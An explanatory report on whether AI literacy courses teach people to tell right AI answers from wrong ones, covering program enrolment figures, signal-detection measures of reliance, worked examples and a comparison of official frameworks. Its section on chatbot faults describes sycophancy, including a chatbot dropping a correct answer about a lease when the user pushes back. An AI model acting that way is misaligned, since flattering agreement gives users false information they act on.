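# Whether AI literacy programs teach people when to rely on AI

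## What AI literacy programs are and what they are meant to do

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence systems. Since 2018, and much faster since 2025, governments, schools, employers and AI companies have set up programs to teach it to people with no technical background. These range from compulsory school lessons that run for years to online courses that take less than twenty minutes. The newer programs mostly deal with chatbots and similar tools, which produce text, images or code on request.

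AI tools are often right and sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers tend to look much like their right ones. Someone who has learned something useful about AI should therefore be better at accepting the good answers and rejecting the bad ones. But a course can also leave people more enthusiastic about AI, or more wary of it, without making them any better at telling the two apart. The figures that organizers publish rarely show which of these has happened, because they mostly count how many people signed up or finished.

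### Where the term comes from

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) gives a widely used definition of AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko based the definition on a review of 150 documents, including research papers, textbooks, course syllabi and opinion polls. They looked for what experts think ordinary learners should understand about AI and what those learners already believe about it, rightly or wrongly. Under this definition, AI literacy requires basic computer skills but not programming.

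One competency on Long and Magerko's list directly concerns reliance. Learners should be able to identify which problems AI handles well and which it handles badly, and use that knowledge to decide when to use AI and when to use human skills. Polls had shown that people's trust in AI depends heavily on the task, so Long and Magerko reasoned that accurate information about each kind of task would lead to better informed choices. This hypothesis is plausible, but it came from a literature review, not an experiment.

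The knowledge also goes out of date. In 2020 they wrote that humans remained better at most tasks involving creativity, emotion, social interaction or applying knowledge from one field to another. ChatGPT appeared two years later, and anyone who followed that list today would turn down a lot of useful help from AI.

The best-known public course, *Elements of AI*, is older than the definition. The Finnish education company MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki launched it in spring 2018 as a free online introduction to AI that needed no programming or complicated mathematics. Finland first aimed to teach the basics to 1 percent of its population, or about 55,000 people. On the course's website, the founders describe their purpose as helping people to be "empowered, not threatened" by AI, so part of the aim from the start was to change how people feel about the technology.

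Governments began promoting AI literacy on a large scale in 2025. In February, the European Union's AI Act began requiring organizations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In May, China's education ministry told schools to build AI into primary and secondary teaching. The United States issued an executive order to promote AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, without obliging employers to take part. The EU has since softened its requirement. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 asks organizations only to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy. Employers must still choose measures that suit their staff and systems, but they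 no longer have to aim for a "sufficient" level, a standard the old wording left vague.

### Kinds of program and their size

Public AI literacy programs fall into roughly four kinds: school curricula, mass online courses for adults, workplace training, and courses run by the companies that make AI. These categories overlap a good deal. For example, AI companies fund teacher training, and governments send workers to courses that technology firms wrote.

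School programs reach the most people at once because pupils have to attend. Beijing enrolled about 1.8 million students when it made AI lessons compulsory in autumn 2025, according to Interface.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) describes free courses for post-secondary students, schoolteachers and the general public. The initiative aims to reach up to one million students and more than 50,000 teachers, and costs $13 million. The student course takes three hours. The course for everyone else will take about 90 minutes, and the minister responsible, Evan Solomon, promised it for December 2026 (Nichols, *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*, 2026).

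OpenAI runs one of the largest company programs. It opened the OpenAI Academy to the public as a free online hub, which it says is meant to help people use AI "more effectively and responsibly" (OpenAI, 2025). More than 4 million people had engaged with the academy's content by September 2026, according to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026), a news summary of the company's own announcement. OpenAI has also pledged $10 million over five years to a separate academy run with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. That academy aims to train 400,000 US schoolteachers, about one in ten.

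Such numbers are easy to misread. "Engaged with" could mean anything from finishing a course to opening a page. The Finnish course has had over 2 million sign-ups, but The Nomad Today reported in 2021 that 15.9% of those who enrolled completed it. If that rate has held, 2 million sign-ups would mean about 320,000 completions, which is still a lot for a voluntary course about AI.

The British figures need even more care. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer on a scheme to train 10 million workers by 2030, reports 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026. This is a count of courses, so a worker who took five would presumably be counted five times. It includes advanced training in data science and machine learning engineering, as well as courses that the eleven partner companies gave their own employees. The companies did the counting themselves, according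 to a note to the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister's written answer in June 2026 to a question about the scheme, reports that the government's AI Skills Hub, the website where the public can find the courses, had 65,965 registered learners in late April. The two figures measure different things, and many people will have trained on the companies' own sites, but the course count does not show that a million members of the public learned the basics of AI.

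### Reliance, trust and two common faults of chatbots

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, for example by sending an email it drafted or taking a route it suggested. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, as when a traveler books a flight because a chatbot wrongly told her she didn't need a visa. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right, as when a chatbot correctly points out that a restaurant bill charges for one dish twice, but the customer pays in full because he has heard that chatbots can't do arithmetic. Calibrated reliance means avoiding both errors as far as possible, and being readier to accept output when the system is usually right and a mistake would do little harm.

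Teachers often use "over-reliance" more loosely, to mean dependence. Mia Travers-Hayward, a policy analyst at the Canadian Teachers' Federation, writes in Policy Options (2026) about students who hand so much of their thinking to chatbots that they stop learning to do it themselves. This is a serious worry, but it is separate from accepting wrong answers, because a pupil who copies ten correct answers depends on the chatbot for all of them without accepting a wrong one.

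Two faults of chatbots make it harder to judge when to rely on them. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, presents as fact. For example, someone asks for a book on the history of her town and receives the title, author and publisher of a book that does not exist. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. For example, a chatbot correctly tells a tenant that his lease requires two months' notice, but when he replies that he is fairly sure it is one, the chatbot apologizes and agrees with him. Sycophancy is awkward to teach about because pushing back on a chatbot sounds like healthy skepticism but can lead to the wrong answer, as it does here.

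Trust is a person's attitude toward an AI system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. People often rely more on systems they trust, but not always. A junior employee may distrust her company's AI tool and use its output anyway because her manager expects it or she is short of time. A doctor may trust a diagnostic system and still check every result because an error could kill someone. Higher reported trust after a course therefore does not show that people act on more AI output, let alone the right output. This matters because several governments name trust itself as a goal. Nichols notes that Canada's training is part of an effort to raise both adoption of AI and trust in it, since some studies find that the country lags on both.

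### The steps from a lesson to a decision

A course can improve how people rely on AI only if it teaches the relevant content, learners absorb it, what they learn changes how they judge particular outputs, and that judgment changes what they do. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for ten references for an essay and get eight real ones and two that it made up.

An AI literacy course might not mention that AI can invent references. The UK government describes its short workplace courses as teaching people to use AI for drafting text, creating content and completing administrative tasks, and a twenty-minute course has little room to cover how drafting goes wrong. If the course does mention invented references, a worker then has to understand and remember the point, which a quiz can test.

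The next step is harder, because knowing that chatbots invent some references does not tell her which two of the ten are false. She needs to recognize, for example, that a very specific reference on an obscure subject is riskier than a famous textbook, or know how to look a reference up. She also has to act on what she knows. The essay is due in the morning, checking ten references will take an hour, and nobody has ever caught her before, so she may fully understand the problem, even suspect the right two, and still hand in all ten.

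Evidence becomes scarcer at each step. A syllabus shows what a course teaches, but it takes a test to show that people learned it, and most of the enrollment figures above come without one. Interface makes the same distinction for employers, noting that completion records can show that training took place but an assessment is needed to show whether understanding improved. It also cites a 2024 review of AI literacy questionnaires and tests, which found that few had gone through more than basic validity checks and none had been tested across cultures. Interface therefore advises against certificates of AI literacy until a validated measure exists, because they could turn training into box-ticking and encourage untested courses. The British government already issues a virtual badge to people who complete approved courses, and OpenAI awards badges to learners who pass an assessment. Even a good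 assessment of knowledge covers only the second of the four steps. Measuring the last step requires observing what people do with real AI output, some of it correct and some of it wrong.

### Four possible results, and who expects them

A course could turn out in several ways for the student with her ten references. It may improve her discrimination, meaning her ability to tell right output from wrong, so that she removes the two false references and keeps the eight real ones. It may make her more enthusiastic, so that she uses all ten and asks for ten more. It may produce blanket skepticism, so that she discards the whole list, losing eight good sources without getting better at spotting false ones. Or it may not change what she does.

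Governments generally expect AI literacy programs to make people both more confident in using AI and better at judging it, and see no tension between the two. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises people both the confidence to use AI and "the judgment to question it". British ministers put more weight on uptake. They want the country to adopt AI faster than any other in the G7, and they present training as a way to get there, noting that only 21% of British workers feel confident using AI at work. The UK government estimates the benefits at over £7.5 billion a year by assuming that each of 10 million trained workers will produce 1% more, though it calls the figure highly uncertain. The calculation has no separate entry for losses from wrong output that newly confident workers might accept, so any such losses would have to be included in the assumed 1%.

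Critics in the teaching profession expect AI literacy programs to encourage enthusiasm at the expense of judgment. According to Travers-Hayward, Canada's strategy is based on the idea that literacy produces trust, trust produces adoption, and adoption produces prosperity. She wants programs to put a critical understanding of AI's risks ahead of "enthusiastic adoption". After the launch, her federation, the Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026), also objected that the initiative puts adoption before safety. She thinks Canadians distrust AI because safeguards are missing and because they see more of the harms than the benefits, not because they are ignorant about it. If she is right, a course could teach people a great deal about AI without changing how much they trust it, and this would not mean the course had failed.

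None of the programs above aims to produce blanket skepticism, but one popular way of teaching could plausibly have that side effect. In American classrooms, AI literacy often means helping children see what chatbots get wrong, according to The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026). Pupils who see mostly mistakes might learn to recognize them, but they might also conclude that chatbots are usually wrong, which is false of current systems. The result depends on whether the lessons include enough correct answers for pupils to learn the difference.

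The prediction of no change gets less attention, perhaps because it supports neither the promoters of these programs nor their critics. It has some precedent. *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* (Patel, 2026) quotes experts who compared Britain's new training site to the "skills toolkits", an online platform that the government launched during the pandemic and closed after two years. The experts were warning about a public service that fails to deliver, and made no claim about how people judge AI output. But a course can't affect the judgment of people who never finish it, and the Finnish completion rate suggests that most people who enroll may not finish.

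## How to tell calibrated reliance from enthusiasm or distrust

Even when researchers record how learners respond to right and wrong AI output, the obvious summaries of those records can mislead them about whether a course produced calibrated reliance, enthusiasm or distrust. A course can lead people to accept more AI answers, or even to get more questions right, without making them better at telling good AI answers from bad ones.

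### Four outcomes and two shares

A person can accept a right answer from an AI, reject a right answer (underreliance), accept a wrong answer (overreliance) or reject a wrong answer. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu set out these four outcomes in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers for Microsoft.

Two numbers capture all four. They are the share of right advice that a person accepts and the share of wrong advice that she accepts, ideally 100% and 0%. The overall acceptance rate combines them, so very different behavior can produce the same rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. If she overrides it exactly when it is wrong, she gets everything right. If she overrides it only when it is right, she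 scores 33.3%. Yet *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists a definition of excessive reliance as accepting advice more often than the system is right, and by that definition she doesn't rely too much in either case.

People often agree with the AI before they see its answer. Someone who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has not relied on a chatbot that tells her so. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore warns that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's. Researchers usually address this by asking for an answer, showing the AI's answer, and asking again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure. Ten of the studies scored every decision, while another ten scored only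 cases where the person and the AI started with different answers, one of which was right.

These measures work best for questions with a single right answer. A chatbot's summary of a report may contain nine true statements and one false one, so whether people accept or reject the whole summary is the wrong thing to measure. One workable approach is to score reliance on each statement separately. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely explored how to measure reliance on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Forecasts need a different method, since nobody can check them until the event happens.

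### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns the two shares into two more useful quantities. In this theory, every AI answer leaves a person with some impression of how believable it is. She may recognize the fact, notice an odd date, or find that a cited source exists. Right answers seem more believable on average, but some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look strange.

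Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression that right answers make and the average impression that wrong answers make. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely impressions vary within each group. The formula is:

d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d' of about 2. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a person with a d' of 0 can't tell the two groups apart. Someone who accepts 84% of both, for example, has a d' of 0.

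The acceptance threshold is how believable an answer has to seem before she accepts it. Lowering it makes her accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and raising it makes her accept fewer of both. Researchers often express the threshold as a number called c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means she leans toward accepting, and a positive c means she leans toward rejecting.

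Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these measures to ten earlier datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those pooled figures give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and rejected most advice that contradicted them.

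### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A learner sees each answer and either accepts it or works the question out alone. When she works alone, she is right half the time, whether or not the AI was right.

Before taking a course, she accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. She gets 72 questions correct by accepting right answers. She rejects 8 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and answers 4 questions in each group correctly on her own, which brings her total to 80.

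The course might change her in one of three ways. She could become an enthusiast, who accepts more right and wrong answers alike, or a skeptic, who accepts fewer of both. Or she could become a discerning learner, who still accepts 90% of right answers but only 35% of wrong ones.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | Threshold (c) | Correct answers if the AI gets 80 of 100 right | Correct answers if the AI gets 50 of 100 right |
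|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | −0.8 | 80 | 57.5 |
| Enthusiast | 97% | 80% | 1.0 | −1.4 | 80.8 | 54.25 |
| Skeptic | 75% | 35% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 76.5 | 60 |
| Discerning learner | 90% | 35% | 1.7 | −0.4 | 82.5 | 63.75 |

The enthusiast and the skeptic have almost the same d' as the learner who has not taken the course. Their thresholds have moved in opposite directions, but little else has changed. Only the discerning learner has become clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

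With the AI that is right 80 times out of 100, the enthusiast's score rises slightly, from 80 to 80.8, because she accepts between five and six more right answers than before and only four more wrong ones. The skeptic's score falls to 76.5 because she rejects 20 right answers, up from 8.

With an AI that is right only half the time, the skeptic rises to 60 and the enthusiast drops to 54.25, which reverses their order even though neither has changed their behavior. The discerning learner does best with both systems.

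### Why the final score can mislead

If organizers judged a course only by how many questions people get right with a fairly accurate AI, they could credit it with teaching judgment when it only taught enthusiasm. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the general point that people who accept more advice "blindly" can get more answers right without getting better at telling good advice from bad. They add that two interventions can raise accuracy equally, one by making people follow the AI more and the other by making them follow it less.

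*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in an experiment with used-car listings. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which can read both photographs and text. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on specifications such as mileage and year, or both.

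Mishra and colleagues defined "appropriate reliance" as reaching the correct final decision. The rate was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% among people who saw everything. The second group accepted right advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%), but it also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% versus 56.2%). The pooled shares give a d' of about 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the second, so both groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the extra information made people follow the AI more often without helping them spot its errors.

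The gain of about five points would have almost vanished if the advice had been right on only half of the listings. With the same acceptance rates, the first group would have made 55.8% correct decisions and the second 56.4%. Someone who accepted every piece of advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, better than any group in the experiment.

When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, participants who could see this also accepted more of the correct advice (80.0%, against 70.8% for those who couldn't) and rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0% against 37.5%). But the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its verdicts matched. Both verdicts came from the same model, and a course that teaches people to look for agreement between an AI's separate outputs could have the same effect if those outputs share the same mistakes. The experiment tested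 changes to a display, however, not a course.

### Why tests full of errors favor skeptics

A test that contains many wrong answers has the opposite bias. Researchers include many because, if an AI is right 95% of the time, a test of 20 typical answers would contain only about one error, too few to measure how well people spot errors. But if half the advice in the test is wrong, a course that only teaches people to doubt will look like a success, as the skeptic's score of 60 shows. The same people could then do worse than before when they use a chatbot that is usually right.

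Counting only the errors learners catch makes this worse. In the worked example, the skeptic and the discerning learner each reject 13 of the 20 wrong answers, so they would get the same mark. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper from an institute developing a commercial test of AI skills, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalizing people who reject them. The skeptic would then lose marks for the 20 right answers she rejected.

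The simplest safeguard is to report the two shares separately. Readers can then work out how the same behavior would turn out with a more or less accurate AI. In the example, the enthusiast does better than the learner without a course when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, and the skeptic does better when it is right less than about 62% of the time. Between those rates, both do worse than the learner without a course. This calculation assumes that people behave the same way in every setting, which may not be true, because learners who notice many AI mistakes in a test may become more suspicious as they go.

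### How the best threshold moves

The best threshold for relying on AI depends on how often the AI is right, how good the person is without it, and how serious each kind of mistake is. A course therefore can't simply teach people to be "careful" or "confident".

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a standard formula for the best threshold, which it treats as a formal version of calibrated trust. Put in terms of accepting and rejecting, a person should reject an answer only if the warning signs she sees are at least a certain number of times as likely to come with a wrong answer as with a right one. That number is the odds that the AI is right, multiplied by the cost of rejecting a right answer and divided by the cost of accepting a wrong one. (The full version also counts the benefits of correct decisions.)

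When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for overriding an AI is 1 if it is right half the time, 4 if it is right 80% of the time and 19 if it is right 95% of the time. So the better the AI, the stronger the warning signs should be before anyone overrides it. The threshold falls when accepting a wrong answer does more harm. If accepting a wrong drug dose is eight times as bad as needlessly checking a right one, the threshold for the 80% system falls from 4 to 0.5, and a nurse should check even doses that look slightly more likely to be right than usual.

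Habits that work well with one model can therefore work badly with a better one. Suppose that the AI in the worked example improves until it gets 95 of the 100 questions right, and everyone goes on accepting and rejecting answers as before. The enthusiast now scores about 94, the discerning learner about 92 and the skeptic about 85, while someone who accepts everything scores 95. The discerning learner still has the best judgment, but her threshold for accepting answers is now too strict. Even with the best possible threshold, she would score just over 95, so her better judgment would gain her very little unless mistakes had serious consequences.

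The person's own ability also matters. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so accepting more of its advice would have helped them a lot. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%), so accepting more advice would have helped little.

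These two quantities also explain a puzzle in the research. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that people working with an AI often score lower than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet researchers find that most of the mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like a reason to follow it less. The learner before the course is in this position with the 80% system. Of her 20 wrong answers, 12 come from accepting wrong advice and only 4 from rejecting right advice. She would still do slightly better by accepting more, because she can't tell which 12 to reject.

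Guo and colleagues split a person's losses into those caused by accepting too much or too little overall and those caused by accepting the wrong items. Before the course, the learner has a d' of 1.0, so even the best threshold would bring her score to only about 80.8 with the 80% system. The enthusiast already scores about that. The skeptic scores more than four points lower and could recover those points just by accepting more. To score clearly above 81, any of them would have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

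Luck is also a problem when researchers judge single decisions. Passi and colleagues discuss an example from Fok and Weld, who study explanations of AI advice. A person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and accepts advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but this time the AI is wrong. Scoring by outcome counts this as overreliance, although accepting the advice was clearly sensible. Fok and Weld propose asking instead whether the person should have expected the AI to do better than she would. This is a good way to judge someone's threshold for accepting advice. It is less useful for judging discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which researchers can measure only by comparing how people respond to advice that turned out right and advice that turned out wrong.

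### Advice that comes as a number

Many AI answers are numbers that a person can move toward without fully accepting, such as a sales forecast or an estimate of what a repair will cost. For these, researchers use the weight of advice. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits it to Harvey and Fischer (1997) and defines it as follows:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

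A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. For example, a homeowner guesses that a new roof will cost $10,000, a chatbot suggests $14,000, and she settles on $13,000. She moved three quarters of the way to the advice, so her weight is 0.75. Her neighbor starts at $12,800, gets the same advice, and also settles on $13,000, so his weight is only about 0.17. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that people with high and low weights can both end up close to the advice, so researchers need the first estimate to calculate the weight.

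People's weights usually fall in between. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. These averages exclude cases where the advice was very close to the person's first forecast, because dividing by a tiny gap can produce absurd values.

On its own, weight of advice has the same weakness as the overall acceptance rate. A weight of 0.41 may be too high for a poor adviser and much too low for an excellent one. To learn whether a course has improved judgment, a researcher would have to give people both accurate and inaccurate advice and compare how much weight they put on each. If both weights rise from 0.4 to 0.6, the learners have become more enthusiastic. They have become more discerning if only the weight on accurate advice rises.

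### What a trust questionnaire can and cannot show

Asking people how much they trust AI is easier than any of this, and it can show whether a course has changed how they feel about AI and perhaps whether they are more willing to try it. A questionnaire can also check one part of calibration. If learners estimate how many of a chatbot's 100 answers will be right, a researcher can compare their estimates with the actual number. People who guess 50 when the real figure is 95 are likely to set their threshold too high.

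But an accurate estimate for the system as a whole doesn't help anyone find the five wrong answers. General trust ratings are even less informative, because whether a high rating is justified depends on the system. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them, and conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

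Questions about future behavior have a similar limit, because people may not do what they say they will. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, for instance, measures "intended reliance", or how willing people say they are to rely on a system for later decisions. The student with an essay due in the morning might well have said beforehand that she would check her references.

Trust ratings could rank courses in the wrong order. With the 80% system, the learner in the worked example accepts 84% of answers before the course. Afterward, the enthusiast accepts about 94%, the skeptic 67% and the discerning learner 79%. If reported trust roughly follows these rates, a questionnaire would show a clear rise for the enthusiast, a sharp drop for the skeptic and little change for the discerning learner. An organizer who wanted more trust would then choose the course that produced the enthusiast, and one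 who wanted more caution would choose the one that produced the skeptic.

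## What government and school programs teach about AI's errors and limits

What a course teaches about AI's mistakes partly determines whether people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only become warier. To get better at it, they need to know what kinds of mistakes to expect and how to check for them.

Official programs can be compared by whether they teach that AI makes errors and why, teach people how to check an answer, warn that chatbots tend to agree with the user, explain when not to use AI, and cover the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

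### The main frameworks

The AILit Framework is the most detailed official account of what schoolchildren should learn about AI. The European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, presented the final version on June 18, 2026. The framework has 19 competences in four domains: Engage with AI (understanding and judging it), Create with AI, Manage AI (deciding which tasks to give it) and Shape AI (improving or designing AI systems). Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, each with an example lesson. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, and the example lessons are partly a response to teachers who wanted something they could use in class.

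The framework is voluntary. Its German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), advises teachers to choose what to emphasize because they can't realistically cover everything in equal detail. A school could therefore follow the framework and spend little time on AI's errors.

The framework may have more influence through testing. It contributes to the media and AI literacy assessment that PISA, the OECD's international comparison of 15-year-olds, will include for the first time in 2029. That assessment is broader than the framework, covering how well pupils navigate digital media that AI increasingly shapes. Many education ministries pay close attention to PISA results, so how the OECD scores the test could affect what schools teach. Like any such test, it will favor pupils who doubt everything unless they also lose marks for rejecting true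 content.

For workers, the closest equivalent is *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, which the U.S. department published in February 2026. It focuses on generative AI and covers five areas: how AI works, what its uses are, how to direct it with good instructions, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. Employers, colleges and state agencies can adapt it as they like. The department hopes AI literacy will bring workers "new productivity and opportunities for career advancement".

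*The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI*, an Associated Press report (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), describes an AI course in Charleston County, South Carolina, a school district with 50,000 students. Thirty-seven US states have published AI guidance for schools, but South Carolina hasn't, so the district wrote its own policy with help from AI for Education, which trains teachers and students. Middle and high school students began the course in the 2026 school year.

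| Does it teach... | AILit Framework (schools) | U.S. Department of Labor framework (workers) | Charleston student course, as Gecker and Bynum describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| that AI makes errors, and why? | Yes. AI "uses probabilities" and can make "fact and fabrication hard to distinguish" | Yes. AI works from "statistical patterns" and can give "confident but incorrect outputs" | Yes. AI can make up studies, and students learn how the tools work |
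| how to check an answer? | Yes. Pupils consult "trusted sources", then accept, revise or reject | Yes. Workers "cross-check" facts and look for gaps and faulty logic | Partly. "Always verify any factual information" |
| that chatbots tend to agree with the user? | Barely. One example lesson mentions "overly-agreeable responses" | No | Not reported |
| when not to use AI? | Yes. Pupils sort tasks under labels that include "Human Only" | Partly. Workers learn "where human input remains essential" | Partly. Students should keep personal information out of AI tools |
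| the risks of frontier AI? | No | No | Not reported |

### Why AI makes mistakes

The AILit Framework and the Labor Department's framework both explain that generative AI makes errors because it produces output that is likely given the patterns in its training data, and likely output is not always true. The AILit Framework adds that the training data may include "unverified information". Both also note that the same input can produce different outputs.

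That last fact could help people catch errors, but neither framework turns it into advice. If a chatbot gives two different dates for the same battle, at least one is wrong, so the learner knows to look it up. Matching answers are less informative, because a model can repeat a mistake.

Neither framework teaches learners even roughly how common AI errors are, although the best threshold for accepting an AI's answer depends on this. The AILit Framework notes that accuracy varies between systems, and in one example lesson, pupils correct a popular myth about AI. The lesson's two examples of myths, that AI "understands like humans" and that it "is always correct", both overrate AI. No example lesson addresses the opposite myth, that chatbots are usually wrong.

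The AILit Framework also teaches pupils that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality", although it can simulate them. Whether or not this accurately describes how AI works internally, it is a poor guide to when AI will fail. Current systems do well on many tasks that seem to need critical thinking, so a pupil who rejects their answers on principle will reject many correct ones. Long and Magerko's 2020 list of things that humans do better than AI became outdated in the same way.

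At a training event for Charleston teachers before the school year, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs AI for Education, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. It labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and garbled dozens of other names. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children "not to over trust these tools".

The demonstration probably lowers trust, but it may teach little about judging answers. Anyone who can read a map can see that "Sopth" is wrong, but people accept mistakes that look right. The map also shows how one tool handles lettering inside a picture, which is weak evidence of how well a chatbot knows geography. A student who asked a current chatbot to list the countries of Africa in text would very probably get a correct list. The demonstration will also stop working once image tools can spell, and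 a class that sees a perfect map may conclude, with as little justification, that AI can be trusted.

The student course is more useful here because it covers the mistake that the student with ten references needs to know about. It uses the familiar example of asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, and shows that the reply may include made-up studies presented with complete confidence.

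Utah has trained over 7,000 teachers in the past year, almost a third of those in its public schools. According to Gecker and Bynum, the training starts with how AI works so that teachers understand bias and hallucinations. Kristina Yamada, a technology specialist at the state's board of education, suggests telling younger children that "a robot can lie". That wording conflicts with the AILit Framework, in which pupils pick out phrases like "AI thinks" and explain why they mislead. A six-year-old can easily understand "lie", but the word suggests an intention to deceive. A child who watches for signs of dishonesty may miss an ordinary hallucination, which comes in the same helpful tone as a correct answer.

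### How to check an answer

The AILit Framework comes closest to teaching calibrated reliance in a competence called "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected." At the basic level, pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a math problem with the method their teacher taught them. At the intermediate level, they plan a day out for a tourist in their hometown. Their teacher gives them AI restaurant recommendations, and they check other sources for any that are outdated, inaccurate or invented. At the advanced level, they compare several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event with trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

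In these lessons, pupils must justify accepting an answer as well as rejecting one. The restaurant lesson is especially good because pupils know the town and can tell whether they judged correctly. But a teacher who picks only lists with invented restaurants will teach pupils to expect them, and the framework has no guidance on how many correct answers to include.

The Labor Department asks workers to cross-check facts and to look for missing steps, flawed logic and faulty assumptions. Checking the reasoning matters because a report can contain only true statements and still reach a bad conclusion. The department also tells workers to apply "greater scrutiny or caution in higher-stakes settings". This is sound advice because the best threshold for relying on AI depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

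The U.S. Department of Labor's one-page summary, *AI Literacy Framework*, omits most of this detail. It describes the fourth content area as assessing results "for accuracy and relevance", without mentioning cross-checking or hallucinations. A training company working only from this page could leave both out.

Charleston's advice to "always verify" facts is simpler and has an advantage over a general warning. If the student with ten references looks up every one, she will find the two false ones and keep the eight real ones, even if she can't tell them apart by sight. Checking can make her much better at separating real references from false ones, while suspicion alone only changes how many she accepts.

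Checking takes time, and few people will check everything a chatbot tells them. A student with an hour to spare and thirty facts in her essay has to choose which to check, and advice to always check doesn't help her choose. It would help her more to know a few rules about where errors tend to occur and which ones would do her the most harm.

### Chatbots that agree too readily

Sycophancy gets much less attention than hallucination. The AILit Framework covers it in a single example lesson, at the advanced level. Pupils look at screenshots from chatbots and apps and discuss whether features such as "streak" counts, character names and "overly-agreeable responses" are meant to keep people engaged. The German edition also discusses AI companions, chatbots that people use for conversation and company. It cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one, and encourages parents and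 teachers to correct the belief that AI gives suitable advice in every situation.

This is worthwhile, but it presents flattery as a way of holding attention, not as a cause of wrong answers. A pupil could understand the lesson and still not realize that a chatbot might abandon a correct answer because she questioned it. She could test this by asking a chatbot something with a known answer, telling it that it is wrong, and seeing whether it changes its answer. None of the 19 competences includes an exercise like this.

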